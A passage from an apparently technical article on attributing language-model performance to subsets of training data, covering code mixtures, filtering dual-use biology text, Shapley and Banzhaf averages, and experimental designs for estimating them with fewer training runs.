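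In relative terms, the model trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on reasoning and 3.4% lower on world knowledge than the model trained on no code. At 75% code, reasoning held up but knowledge was down 31%. With no text, reasoning was down 18.3% and knowledge 86%.

If the 25% mixture is the full mixture, then replacing its code with text lowers reasoning scores by about 3% and raises knowledge scores by about 3%. In terms of the formula, code is more useful than text for the reasoning benchmarks and less useful for the factual ones. The mixture with code has a quarter less text, so its lower knowledge score doesn't mean that code damages what a model knows.

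The results on programming tests show why a single gradient is not enough. The model trained without code scored zero, and the model trained only on code scored 2.6 times as high as the one trained on 25% code. The first quarter of the code therefore produced about 38% of the code-only model's score, almost twice as much per token as the rest.

### When the model trains on it

Training on the same tokens in a different order can give different results. Aryabumi and colleagues tested this with four models trained on 400 billion tokens each. They then trained every model on another 32 billion tokens of text and 8 billion of code in a *cooldown*, a short final stage with more high-quality data and progressively smaller changes to the parameters.

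| First 400 billion tokens | Text / code (billions) | Reasoning, before → after cooldown | Knowledge, before → after | Programming, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 / 0 | 49.0 → 54.1 | 9.5 → 11.1 | 0.4 → 4.4 |
| Half code throughout | 200 / 200 | 51.8 → 53.2 | 8.1 → 11.1 | 9.0 → 8.4 |
| Half code, then 90% text | 280 / 120 | 53.0 → 54.9 | 9.9 → 10.9 | 4.8 → 5.8 |
| All code, then 90% text | 180 / 220 | 53.3 → 52.1 | 9.5 → 10.3 | 4.1 → 7.5 |

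The model with half code throughout and the model that began with only code were trained on nearly the same total amounts of code and text. Before cooldown, the model that began with only code scored less than half as much on programming, despite training on slightly more code, but did better on both reasoning and knowledge. The half-code model scored 8.6 points higher on programming than the text-only model, and the code-first model scored 3.7 points higher.

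The paper's headline gains from code, 8.2% on reasoning (4.0 points) and 4.2% on world knowledge (0.4 points), come from comparing the third row with the first before cooldown. After cooldown, the reasoning gain shrank to 0.8 points, and the text-only model was 0.2 points ahead on world knowledge. The model that began with code was 4.3 points ahead of the text-only model on reasoning before cooldown and 2.0 points behind it afterward.

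After cooldown, though, all four models have trained on some code, so the comparison measures how much early code helps a model that also gets code at the end. It seems to help little, except on programming. With just 8 billion tokens of late code and the other high-quality data, the text-only model's programming score rose to 4.4. The third model had reached 4.8 after 120 billion tokens of earlier code.

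Aryabumi and colleagues also ran a cooldown without code on the third model. With the same number of tokens, the version with code scored 3.7% higher on reasoning, 6.8% higher on knowledge and 20% higher on programming. A subset can therefore look much more valuable per token when tested in the final stage than when tested over all of training.

This matters because starting from a partly trained model, or *checkpoint*, takes much less compute than training from scratch. But if the comparison model starts from a checkpoint that was already trained on text similar to the subset, the result can't show what would have happened if the subset had never been included.

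Comparing released models can also bring back the problem of unequal amounts of training. Petty and colleagues cite two pairs, Llama 2 with Code Llama and Gemma with CodeGemma. In each pair, the developers made the code version by training the original further on code, so it had more training in total.

### Filtering out dual-use biology

A fixed budget makes the most sense when researchers want to remove a subset without harming anything else. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could be used for weapons as well as for legitimate research. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data with a larger share of science.

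Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 listed terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final one. To reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model, the filtered model trained on some of the remaining text twice, so its training data contained slightly more of everything else.

The weak filter was identical in the main stage. In the final stage, a classifier checked the documents that the word list had flagged and removed only those it classified as dual-use, about 5% of the total. The researchers replaced these with flagged documents that had passed the classifier, to keep the amount of science about the same.

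The researchers measured the intended effect with questions on dual-use biology, asked either as ordinary multiple choice or by having the model rate each answer separately. Random guessing would score 25% in both formats. Of the other benchmarks, MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, PIQA and HellaSwag test everyday common sense, and Lambada tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage.

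| Filter | Dual-use, multiple choice | Dual-use, answers rated separately | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | Lambada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 55.8 | 47.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 55.9 | 47.3 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 55.8 | 54.1 |

Removing the biology text had a large effect on the dual-use questions and almost none on common sense. O'Brien and colleagues accurately report no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The near-zero effect on HellaSwag means that the biology text was about as useful for that benchmark as the text that replaced it, so it may still have contributed to the score.

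Replacement data can affect MMLU scores. The strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1, although the two differed only in the final 50 billion tokens. A plausible reason for the smaller drop is that the proportion of science was kept steady. The strong filter also removed a lot of harmless biology because its word list included terms like "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". A much more selective version of the classifier removed only 0.9% of the documents in the main stage.

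The 7-point rise on Lambada is harder to explain. It accounts for nearly all of the weak filter's apparent improvement on the four general benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues also trained two models that used the classifier in the main stage. Of the four filtered models, the two with the classifier in the final stage scored 54.1 and 51.8 on Lambada, while the two without it scored 47.3 and 48.9. This suggests that the final-stage data caused the rise, but it isn't obvious why more biology papers would help a model guess the last word of a passage. With only four models, the difference could also be chance.

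O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of dual-use papers, and found them much more resistant to regaining the knowledge than models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training. Adding the text back at that point did not simply undo its removal, so measuring its effect then would have greatly understated how much the same kind of text contributes when it is included from the start.

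## Averaging a subset's effect over combinations of the others

The effect of books in the invented example ranges from 2 to 18 points, depending on the other data. Averaging these numbers makes sense when nobody knows what the other data will be. For example, a publisher negotiating a licence can't tell which other publishers will sign, and a developer may lose some of its current sources.

Averaging also helps with redundant data, whose removal effects can all be near zero. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme case in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. They planted misleading examples in an image classifier's training data and measured how strongly the classifier favoured the wrong label for a test image. Removing up to half of the training data at random made no difference, so the removal effect of any single example was close to zero,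 even though some of the examples had clearly caused the error. Individual examples mattered only in models trained on roughly 10% to 50% of the data, so an average has to include combinations of that size to detect their effects.

### Three sets of weights

Let n be the number of subsets. An average effect of subset i has the form

average effect = Σ weight(S) × Δᵢ(S),

where S runs over all combinations of the other subsets, Δᵢ(S) is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) as before, and the weights sum to 1. Only the weights differ from one kind of average to another. In the table, s is the number of subsets in S.

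| Average | Weight on each combination S | With three subsets: neither of the others, each one alone, both |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | s!(n − 1 − s)!/n! | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(n−1) | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Average effect at inclusion probability p | p^s (1 − p)^(n−1−s) | (1 − p)², p(1 − p), p² |

The *Shapley value* comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide what a group of players earns together. It is the average gain from adding subset i, taken over every order in which the subsets can be added one at a time. There are n! orders, and in s!(n − 1 − s)! of them the subsets that come before i are exactly those in S.

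The *Banzhaf value* weights every combination equally. It is the same as a main effect in a full factorial experiment, where researchers test every combination of several factors.

The average in the last row is over random combinations that include each of the other subsets independently with probability p. It equals the Banzhaf value when p is 1/2, the removal effect when p is 1, and the effect of adding the subset to an empty training set when p is 0.

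Lin and colleagues prove that drawing p uniformly from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. For a fixed p, the size of S follows a binomial distribution with n − 1 trials. When p is uniform, each size from 0 to n − 1 has probability 1/n. Combinations of the same size are equally likely by symmetry, and there are (n − 1)!/(s!(n − 1 − s)!) of size s. Dividing 1/n by that number gives s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight.

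You can also see this without algebra by giving every subset a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Sorting the subsets by arrival time puts them in a random order. If subset i arrives at time p, each of the others has arrived earlier with probability p.

### The averages for web pages, books and code

Three subsets have six possible orders. Each row of the table gives the gain in score when each subset arrives.

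| Order | Web pages | Books | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, books, code | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Web, code, books | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Books, web, code | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| Books, code, web | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| Code, web, books | 19 | 2 | 6 |
| Code, books, web | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 71/6 = 11.83 | 59/6 = 9.83 | 32/6 = 5.33 |

Every row sums to 27, the full mixture's lead over the untrained model, so the Shapley values do too.

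The Banzhaf value is easier to compute because it equals the mean score of the models trained with a subset minus the mean score of the models trained without it. Each of the four models trained with web pages has a counterpart trained on the same other data without them, and averaging the four differences in score gives the same result as subtracting one group's mean score from the other's.

| Subset | Mean score with it | Mean score without it | Banzhaf value |
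|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | (45 + 47 + 50 + 52)/4 = 48.5 | (25 + 43 + 31 + 48)/4 = 36.75 | 11.75 |
| Books | (43 + 47 + 48 + 52)/4 = 47.5 | (25 + 45 + 31 + 50)/4 = 37.75 | 9.75 |
| Code | (31 + 50 + 48 + 52)/4 = 45.25 | (25 + 45 + 43 + 47)/4 = 40 | 5.25 |

These sum to 26.75, slightly less than the total gain.

Lin and colleagues use the same identity for any fixed p, and it allows these averages to be estimated by regression on randomly chosen combinations. It doesn't carry over to the Shapley value if one draws a new p for each model and compares the two means, because a model trained on web pages is then more likely to have had a high p, and so to have been trained on books and code as well. For web pages, the raw difference would be 16.83 points instead of 11.83.

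### Interactions

The *interaction* of two subsets is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For web pages and books, next to some other data S, it is

v(S ∪ {W, B}) − v(S ∪ {W}) − v(S ∪ {B}) + v(S).

Without code, this is 47 − 45 − 43 + 25 = −16. Web pages alone add 20 points and books alone add 18, but together they add 22 instead of 38. With code in the mixture, the interaction is 52 − 50 − 48 + 31 = −15. Code hardly interacts with web pages or books. Its interaction with each is −1 when the other is absent and 0 when the other is present.

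The interactions determine how an average effect changes with p. In the example, the average effects are:

- web pages: 20 − 17p + p²
- books: 18 − 17p + p²
- code: 6 − 2p + p²

The first number in each line is the subset's effect when there is no other data. The coefficient of p is the sum of the subset's interactions with each of the other two when the third is absent, so for web pages it is −16 − 1 = −17. The coefficient of p² is the three-way interaction, which is how much adding code changes the interaction between web pages and books. That interaction goes from −16 to −15, so the coefficient is −15 − (−16) = 1.

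This explains why the Shapley and Banzhaf values are close here. The average of p² over a uniform p is 1/3, while p² at p = 1/2 is 1/4, so each Shapley value is larger by 1/12, or 0.083. If subsets interacted only in pairs, the two values would be equal. They can differ greatly when many subsets overlap. Suppose any one of ten identical archives raises the score by 20 points on its own. The Shapley value of each is 20/10 = 2. The Banzhaf value is 20/512, or about 0.04, because an archive makes a difference only when all nine others are missing.

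### What the axioms require

People often prefer the Shapley value because it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. Machine-learning papers usually list four: efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three, including the null-player condition in efficiency. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the proof of uniqueness needs the axioms to hold only for one game and the games that can be built from its parts, not for every possible set of scores. Here, that means one full mixture and mixtures with some subsets dropped.

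*Efficiency* requires the values to sum to the total gain. This is useful for dividing a fixed payment, although one could also rescale the Banzhaf values to the right total. A developer deciding which data to keep doesn't need this property. The total is also debatable, since it attributes the model's entire lead over guessing to the data and none to the architecture or the engineers.

Under *symmetry*, two subsets must get the same value if they have the same effect as each other when added to any combination of the remaining subsets. This is hard to dispute as a way to measure contribution, but if the values determine payments, a website that reprints a newspaper's articles could earn as much as the newspaper.

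The *null player* axiom, which seems the safest of the four, assigns zero to a subset that never changes the score. Few real subsets meet this condition. At a fixed token budget, even a file of random characters affects the score, because it displaces useful text.

*Linearity* requires a subset's value for the sum of two benchmark scores to equal the sum of its values for each score. A team can therefore calculate values for each benchmark separately and combine them afterwards. Similarly, because v(S) is an average over seeds, averaging the values calculated for each seed gives the values for v. Linearity doesn't cover nonlinear changes of scale, however. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) points out that replacing an error measure with its square root can change which data ranks highest by Shapley or Banzhaf value, although the ranking of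 models and the ranking of data by removal effect stay the same.

Every average in the first table satisfies symmetry, null player and linearity, so of the Shapley value's four axioms, only efficiency gives a reason to prefer it to the others. Diehl and Wilson argue that the axioms matter only if the people affected agree to them and to how to score the models that nobody has trained.

### Models nobody would train

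More than half of the Shapley value of web pages, 6.67 of the 11.83 points, comes from comparing a model trained only on web pages with a model trained on nothing. Nobody would use the second model, and its score is partly a matter of convention. If the benchmark requires written answers in a set format, an untrained model produces gibberish and scores 0 rather than 25. Changing that one number adds 8.33 points to every Shapley value but doesn't change the removal effects. Code's share of the total Shapley value rises from 20% to 26%, and the share of web pages falls from 44% to 39%.

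Diehl and Wilson tested how much such conventions matter when valuing individual records in five small datasets. They set a minimum training set size, varied it up to 10% of the full data, and gave any smaller set the score of an untrained model. On a credit dataset, changing the minimum could move the median record's Shapley payout by about five times the average payout. It had much less effect on rankings by Banzhaf value. The problem is probably worse for language models, which they did not test, because language models need a lot of text before they score above chance on many benchmarks.

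The Banzhaf rankings are steadier because most combinations contain about half of the subsets. With the Pile's 22 sources, the Shapley value gives the empty combination a weight of 1/22, while the Banzhaf value gives it about one in two million. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Shapley weights and pads any training set that is too small with uninformative examples, such as ones with shuffled labels.

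For a developer, the better reply is to choose weights near the mixtures of real interest. If the final mixture will contain nearly everything, p should be high:

| Subset | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 20 | 11.75 | 5.51 | 4 |
| Books | 18 | 9.75 | 3.51 | 2 |
| Code | 6 | 5.25 | 5.01 | 5 |

Code overtakes books at p = 0.8 and web pages at about p = 0.93. Another option is to keep the web pages in every mixture, as almost any developer would, and average only over the rest. The average effect is then 2 for books and 5 for code.

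Values computed with these weights do not satisfy efficiency, and someone has to choose the weights. That seems acceptable for a developer, because p has a plain meaning, the chance that each other source will be available. It is harder to justify in a dispute over payment, where books would get almost twice as many points as code at p = 0.5 but fewer than code at p = 0.9.

### Averages that cancel

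A subset's average effect is zero if it never changes the score, but also if its gains in some combinations cancel its losses in others. Suppose a model scores 25 with no training data, 29 with subset X, 35 with subset Y and 31 with both. Adding X raises the score by 4 points when there is no other data and lowers it by 4 points when Y is already included, so X's Shapley value and Banzhaf value are both zero. A developer who concludes that X is harmless and keeps it with Y will have a model that scores 31 instead of 35.

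The remedy is to report the interaction, here 31 − 29 − 35 + 25 = −8, or at least the smallest and largest effects, alongside the average. With two subsets, this takes no extra training. With twenty, there are 190 pairs, and a few dozen trained models are too few to estimate every pair's interaction separately from the average effects.

### Splitting a subset

Splitting the web pages into two random halves lowered their ranking by removal effect, but with the Shapley value the incentive runs the other way. Suppose again that losing one half costs 0.5 points, whatever else is in the mixture. There are now four subsets, and the values become:

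| | Shapley value, before → after | Banzhaf value, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, total | 11.83 → 14.5 | 11.75 → 11.75 |
| Books | 9.83 → 7.25 | 9.75 → 5.875 |
| Code | 5.33 → 5.25 | 5.25 → 5.125 |
| Sum | 27 → 27 | 26.75 → 22.75 |

Web pages and books overlap, so whichever comes first in the order gets most of the gain they share. A single block of web pages comes before the books in half of all orders, but if the block is split in two, at least one half comes before the books in two thirds of them. Splitting the web pages therefore raises their total credit by 2.67 points, mostly at the expense of the books.

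The total Banzhaf value of the web pages stays the same, as it does whenever an owner splits a subset in two. But the other subsets' values fall, so dividing a fixed sum in proportion to Banzhaf values still raises the web pages' share from 44% to 52%.

Splitting can also increase a provider's share when datasets are valuable only in combination. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two providers whose data is worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one provider splits its data into two parts, both of which are needed, each of the three parts gets 1/3, and that provider's total rises to 2/3. They prove that no payment rule can both match the Shapley values of the submitted datasets in every case and stop providers from gaining in this way.

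Lee and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an image generator that they trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. Splitting the Google and Sprite sets into groups of 20 and 10 raised those brands' shares enough that each got more credit than Vodafone for pictures made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

They solve this by calculating a Shapley value for every item and adding up the values within each group. They prove that no other method satisfies the usual axioms while also keeping a group's value independent of how the other data is grouped. This is hardly practical for language models, because even their fast algorithm needs at least on the order of one evaluation per item. If each evaluation required retraining, that would mean training about as many models as there are documents.

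Burnat and Davidson instead group near-identical items before calculating values. In tests on synthetic data, providers who submitted copies under several names earned 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under this method. But two random halves of a web crawl contain few near-identical pages, so detecting a provider who splits a crawl between accounts takes other evidence, such as links between those accounts.

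None of this matters much to a developer studying its own data, because nobody is trying to cheat. But Shapley values still depend on how the data is divided into categories, so values from studies with different categories aren't comparable.

### Fair shares and good choices

In the invented example, keeping the two subsets with the highest Shapley values, web pages and books, gives the lowest-scoring pair. Together they score 47, while books and code score 48, and web pages and code score 50.

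Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that Shapley values may not contain the information needed to choose between datasets. In one case, three clients hold three different kinds of data, and every pair of clients scores 2/3. In another, clients 1 and 2 hold the same two kinds and client 3 holds the remaining one, so clients 1 and 2 score 2/3 together but clients 1 and 3 score 1. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases. Wang and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about the scores, a test based only on Shapley values can compare two datasets no better than random guessing.

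Selection by Shapley value does work when the data mixes clean and mislabelled examples and replacing a mislabelled one with a clean one never lowers the score, because the clean examples then have the highest values. It also works when each item has a fixed worth and the score rises with the total worth of the selected items. The invented scores violate this second condition, because web pages score higher than code when each is used alone (45 to 31) but lower when each is combined with books (47 to 48).

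*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) proposes breaking the validation score into simpler functions on which Shapley values are informative, instead of just taking the items with the highest values. With only a handful of subsets, it is simpler to use the comparison that matches the decision. A developer who has to drop one subset should drop the one with the smallest removal effect, which is books in the example.

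### Languages as players

*ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest recent use of Shapley values for whole subsets of pretraining data. It treats ten languages as players to predict how the mix of languages affects a model. The payoff of a combination is the reduction in loss on test text in a given language after training on equal shares of the languages in the combination. Every combination uses the same number of tokens, so a language's value for a particular test language can be negative even if its text would help when added without reducing the amount of text in the other languages.

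Exact values would require training 1,023 models. Cao and colleagues approximated them from a single training run of a model with 50 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 50 billion tokens. By default, the approximation treats the languages' effects as additive at each training step, so within a step there are no interactions and every average in this section would give the same number.

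They rescale the values for each test language so that the largest is 1, average them, weighting each language by its share of the mixture, and put the result into a formula for the loss. For models it had not been fitted to, the formula explained at least 99% of the variation in loss for Chinese, Spanish and Japanese across sizes from 50 million to 1.46 billion parameters. It also captured effects between language families, which an earlier formula had assumed did not exist. For example, Japanese text helped with Chinese much more than Spanish text did.

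The values barely changed with model size. For six languages, the values from a 50-million-parameter model and a 243-million-parameter model had a correlation of 0.999, or 0.989 excluding each language's effect on itself.

The practical gains were smaller. The mixture chosen with the formula had a total loss of 24.108 over the ten languages, compared with 24.440 for equal shares, a reduction of 1.4%. For HellaSwag, the formula gave a mixture with 95.7% English. The model trained on it answered 35.6% of the questions correctly on average over five languages, compared with 35.5% for one trained on the natural proportions of a large web dataset, a difference too small to mean anything. The Shapley values serve here only as coefficients in a forecast, so their fairness is irrelevant, and another average would work as well if it predicted the loss as accurately.

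### Prices, and markets with many owners

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to set payments for data. The price per token starts from a base rate and rises with a score that combines the text's quality (25%), its removal effect (35%), a gradient-based estimate of its influence (20%) and its Shapley value (20%). Xu, Luo and colleagues tested the parts of this score on twelve small sources of instructions, mathematics and code, using a simple classifier in place of the language model.

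The ranking of sources by Shapley value had almost no correlation with the ranking by removal effect, at −0.04 on average. The removal effect scored 0.99, but the reference was itself a removal effect from the same classifier, so this shows only that the calculation is consistent. The low figure doesn't count against the Shapley value either, because the two rankings have a correlation of −0.5 in the invented example, which has no noise. The more serious problem is that there is too little evidence to base a price on. Each source had only about three training examples, and even the top source for each subject had a slightly negative removal effect, meaning that the classifier did better without it.

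With many owners the picture becomes simpler, at least in theory. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep one dataset fixed and let the number of owners, I, grow. They assume that the other datasets are independent draws from a common population and that the score depends smoothly on the overall make-up of the pooled data. The Shapley value of the fixed dataset then approaches

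(n/n̄) × c × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(I − 1))/I,

where n is the size of the dataset, n̄ is the average size of the others, and c measures how its content differs from the rest in ways that affect the score. The bracketed sum grows like the logarithm of I, so the value shrinks like log I/I.

The formula resembles the one for removal at a fixed token budget, where only the difference from average usefulness mattered. By the same approximation, the dataset's removal effect is about (n/n̄) × c/I. With 1,000 owners, the Shapley value is about 7.5 times the removal effect. Because this factor is the same for every owner, both measures rank the owners in nearly the same order. In a large market of small, independent sources, the extra computation needed for the Shapley value may therefore add little to the ranking. But in a mixture of a few large, overlapping subsets, like web pages and books, the rankings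 can differ completely.

The formula is also less useful for dividing money than for ranking. Because c measures a difference from the average, the formula's values for all the owners sum to roughly zero, while the Shapley values must sum to the total gain, so the part that the formula leaves out accounts for nearly all of the total. For an owner with unusual data, that part is negligible once I is very large, but its relative size shrinks only like 1/log I. Tamine and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with up to 3,500 owners and a made-up score function, and three standard ways of estimating Shapley values moved closer to it as owners were added. They did not train any models, and they note that their assumptions exclude scores from complex training procedures.

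## Getting the estimate from fewer training runs

To calculate a Shapley or Banzhaf value exactly, researchers need a score for every combination of subsets. With n subsets, they must train 2^n − 1 models, because only the empty combination needs no training. Longpre and colleagues trained ten models to study the removal of nine domains from the Pile, but exact values for those domains would have required 511.

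Researchers can reduce the number of training runs by training on a few chosen combinations of the data's parts and estimating the averages from the results. They can work out in advance what errors this choice will introduce. They can also replace some runs with a calculation that predicts their results and takes less compute, but they still have to do the training to find out how far off the predictions are.

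### Half of the combinations

In a *fractional factorial design*, researchers train on a balanced selection of the combinations. Suppose there is money for only four of the eight models in the invented example. A natural selection is web pages alone, books alone, code alone and all three together, with scores of 45, 43, 31 and 52. Each subset is in two of the four models, so its average effect seems easy to estimate:

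- web pages: (45 + 52)/2 − (43 + 31)/2 = 11.5
- books: (43 + 52)/2 − (45 + 31)/2 = 9.5
- code: (31 + 52)/2 − (45 + 43)/2 = −2.5

The averages over all eight models were 11.75, 9.75 and 5.25. The estimates from the four models are close to these for web pages and books, but the estimate for code is negative, even though adding code raises the score in every combination.

This happens because code is present in exactly those models where web pages and books are both present or both absent. Comparing the models with and without code is therefore the same as comparing models that have both or neither of the other two sources with models that have only one. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. Web pages and books overlap, so having both adds much less than the sum of their separate gains, and the comparison attributes that shortfall to code.

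The interaction between web pages and books is −16 without code and −15 with it, or −15.5 on average. The estimate for code includes half of that, which changes it from 5.25 to −2.5. The estimate for web pages includes half of the interaction between books and code, but that interaction averages −0.5, so the estimate is off by only 0.25.

The other four models make the opposite error:

| Subset | Estimate from W, B, C, WBC | Estimate from none, WB, WC, BC | All eight models |
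|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 11.5 | 12 | 11.75 |
| Books | 9.5 | 10 | 9.75 |
| Code | −2.5 | 13 | 5.25 |

Training each of the four models with more seeds would not reduce the error, because it isn't due to chance. The same money would be better spent on the four models that include web pages, which give exactly the 2 points for books and 5 for code found earlier.

Factorial designs are attractive because every comparison uses every model. With 16 models, an average effect is the difference between two means of eight scores each. Its variance from run-to-run noise is an eighth of that of the difference between two single models' scores.

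### Five switches in sixteen combinations

With more factors, researchers can arrange for each effect to mix only with interactions among many factors at once, which they hope are small. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, did this with five changes to a small language model. The changes are model ingredients rather than subsets of data:

- a gate on the attention layers, which let the model draw on earlier words
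- Muon, a different algorithm for updating the parameters
- extra normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range
- "experts", parts of the network that are active for only some tokens
- a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with another mechanism

Five switches have 32 settings. Sengupta trained models for the 16 settings that have an odd number of switches on, with two seeds each and about 300 million tokens of web text per run. These runs can't separate the effect of any one switch from the four-way interaction of the other four, or the interaction of any two switches from the three-way interaction of the other three.

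The outcome was loss rather than a benchmark score. On average, experts lowered the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019. Differences of up to about 0.004 could be chance. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model, but raised it by an average of 0.002 across the 16 combinations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A team that tested each ingredient separately would have adopted the gate for a benefit that mostly disappears when it is combined with the others.

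Six of the ten pairwise interactions were also larger than chance would explain. If the three-way interactions are negligible, the largest of the six means that using Muon reduces the benefit of the hybrid by about 0.024, and vice versa, which is more than the average benefit of normalisation. Sengupta still reasonably concludes that the large gains are mostly additive.

The same design works for data if a switch being "on" means that a subset is in the mixture. With five subsets, the combinations of even size seem to be the better half to use. These are the empty combination, the ten pairs and the five groups of four. The empty combination needs no training, and the groups of four are needed to calculate removal effects. Adding the full mixture brings the total to 16 trained models, which are enough to calculate both the average effects and all five removal effects. Sengupta used the odd-sized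 half, which has no model with four switches on, so we can't tell from those results whether removing the gate from the best model would help.

The assumption that higher-order interactions are small is less safe for data, because duplicated text creates interactions of every order. Suppose all five subsets are identical archives, and including one or more of them raises the score by 20 points. The 16 models trained on odd-sized combinations all get the same score, because each combination contains at least one archive, so the estimated effect of each archive is zero. The 16 even-sized combinations give an estimate of 2.5 points per archive. The true average effect is 20/16, or 1.25 points.

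Researchers can also test eight subsets in 16 runs, which separates each subset's average effect from the pairwise interactions but doesn't separate those interactions from one another. Separating the interactions too takes 64 runs. At Tice and colleagues' rate of 20,000 chip-hours per run, 16 runs would take 320,000 chip-hours, compared with 5.1 million for all 256 combinations. Researchers also have to decide on the token budget first, because with a fixed budget, training on one small subset means repeating it many times.

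### Random combinations and a regression

Instead of choosing the combinations by a scheme, researchers can draw them at random. Lin and colleagues turned this into a general method for estimating average effects, originally for single training examples. With subsets in place of examples, it works as follows:

1. Make a list of inclusion probabilities, for example 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
2. For each training run, draw one probability p from the list. Then include each subset with probability p, independently of the others.
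3. Train a model on the subsets drawn.
4. For each subset, record 1/p if the model had it and −1/(1 − p) if it did not.
5. Test the models and fit a linear regression of their scores on the recorded numbers.
6. Multiply each coefficient by c, the mean of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the list. For the four probabilities above, c is about 5.2.

The odd-looking numbers in step 4 make the regression return the right average. For a given p, the recorded number X has a mean of zero, because p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 0. Its mean square is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1/(p(1 − p)). And if Y is the model's score, the mean of X × Y is

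p × (1/p) × E[Y | subset in] − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) × E[Y | subset out],

which is simply the mean score with the subset minus the mean score without it. That difference is the average effect at p. A regression coefficient here is the mean of X × Y divided by the mean of X², so it equals the average effect divided by c. The random draws also leave the numbers for different subsets uncorrelated, which allows the regression to separate them.

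Recording each subset as 1 or 0 and comparing means would repeat the error from the previous section, where web pages seemed to add 16.83 points instead of 11.83. The coding avoids this by giving rare events more weight. At p = 0.9, a subset counts as 1.11 when present and −10 when absent.

This weighting also means that the method can only approximate the Shapley value. To get the exact value, p would have to range from 0 to 1, and c would then be infinite. Lin and colleagues cut off both ends of the range and prove that the resulting error is small if the cut is small.

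Random draws turn the overlap between web pages and books into extra noise, instead of mixing it into the estimated effect of code every time, as a fixed fraction does. This noise shrinks slowly as the number of runs grows. In the invented example, even if seeds made no difference, that one interaction would leave a standard error of roughly 2 points on each effect with 16 random draws at p = 0.5, whereas eight planned runs would give the exact answer. Random combinations make sense when there are too many subsets for a balanced plan.

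### What LASSO saves

With an ordinary regression, there have to be more runs than subsets. Lin and colleagues get below this limit with *LASSO*, a regression that minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients).

The second term penalizes every non-zero coefficient, so LASSO sets most of them to exactly zero. The researcher chooses the λ that gives the best predictions of scores left out of the fit. If only k of N effects are non-zero, a number of runs proportional to k × log N is enough.

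In one test with planted images, 20 of about 50,000 images were misleading. With about 2,500 models and knockoffs, a safeguard against false findings, the method found 59% of the planted images, and 95% of the images it picked out were planted. An ordinary regression would have needed more than 50,000 models.

The assumption that few effects are non-zero suits planted images much better than broad categories of text. Web pages, books, code and academic papers probably all matter to a general benchmark, in which case LASSO has no effects to set to zero. Even with the Olmo team's 480 subsets, LASSO might not reduce the number of training runs. If only ten subsets mattered, the rule behind the 2,500 models would require about 700 models, while an ordinary regression could be fitted with as few as 481.

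Researchers can use the same trained models for every benchmark, since only steps 5 and 6 change. They can also draw combinations at two levels, first choosing categories and then publishers within each chosen category, and estimate the effects of both from one set of models. Lin and colleagues did this with product reviews, grouping 300,000 users into 300 periods. With 1,500 models, the two-level version found 60% of the users who had planted misleading reviews, while the one-level version found none.

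In the largest experiments, each run started from the model trained on all the data and trained it further on the chosen combination of subsets, which kept the compute manageable. This is risky for pretraining data because that model has already learned from the subsets the run is supposed to leave out.

### Random orders, with stored results

Researchers can estimate Shapley values more directly by averaging each subset's gains over a few randomly drawn orders instead of every order. The estimates still sum to the right total.

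Storing each score reduces the number of training runs, because different orders pass through some of the same combinations. In the invented example, the order "web, books, code" requires models trained on W, WB and WBC. The order "books, web, code" then requires only one new model, trained on B. Most of the saving comes at the start and end of the orders. With ten subsets, there are only ten combinations of size one and ten of size nine, but 252 of size five, so combinations around size five rarely recur.

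Drawing each order together with its reverse helps even more. Take "web, books, code" and "code, books, web":

| | First order | Reverse | Mean | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 20 | 4 | 12 | 11.83 |
| Books | 2 | 17 | 9.5 | 9.83 |
| Code | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.33 |

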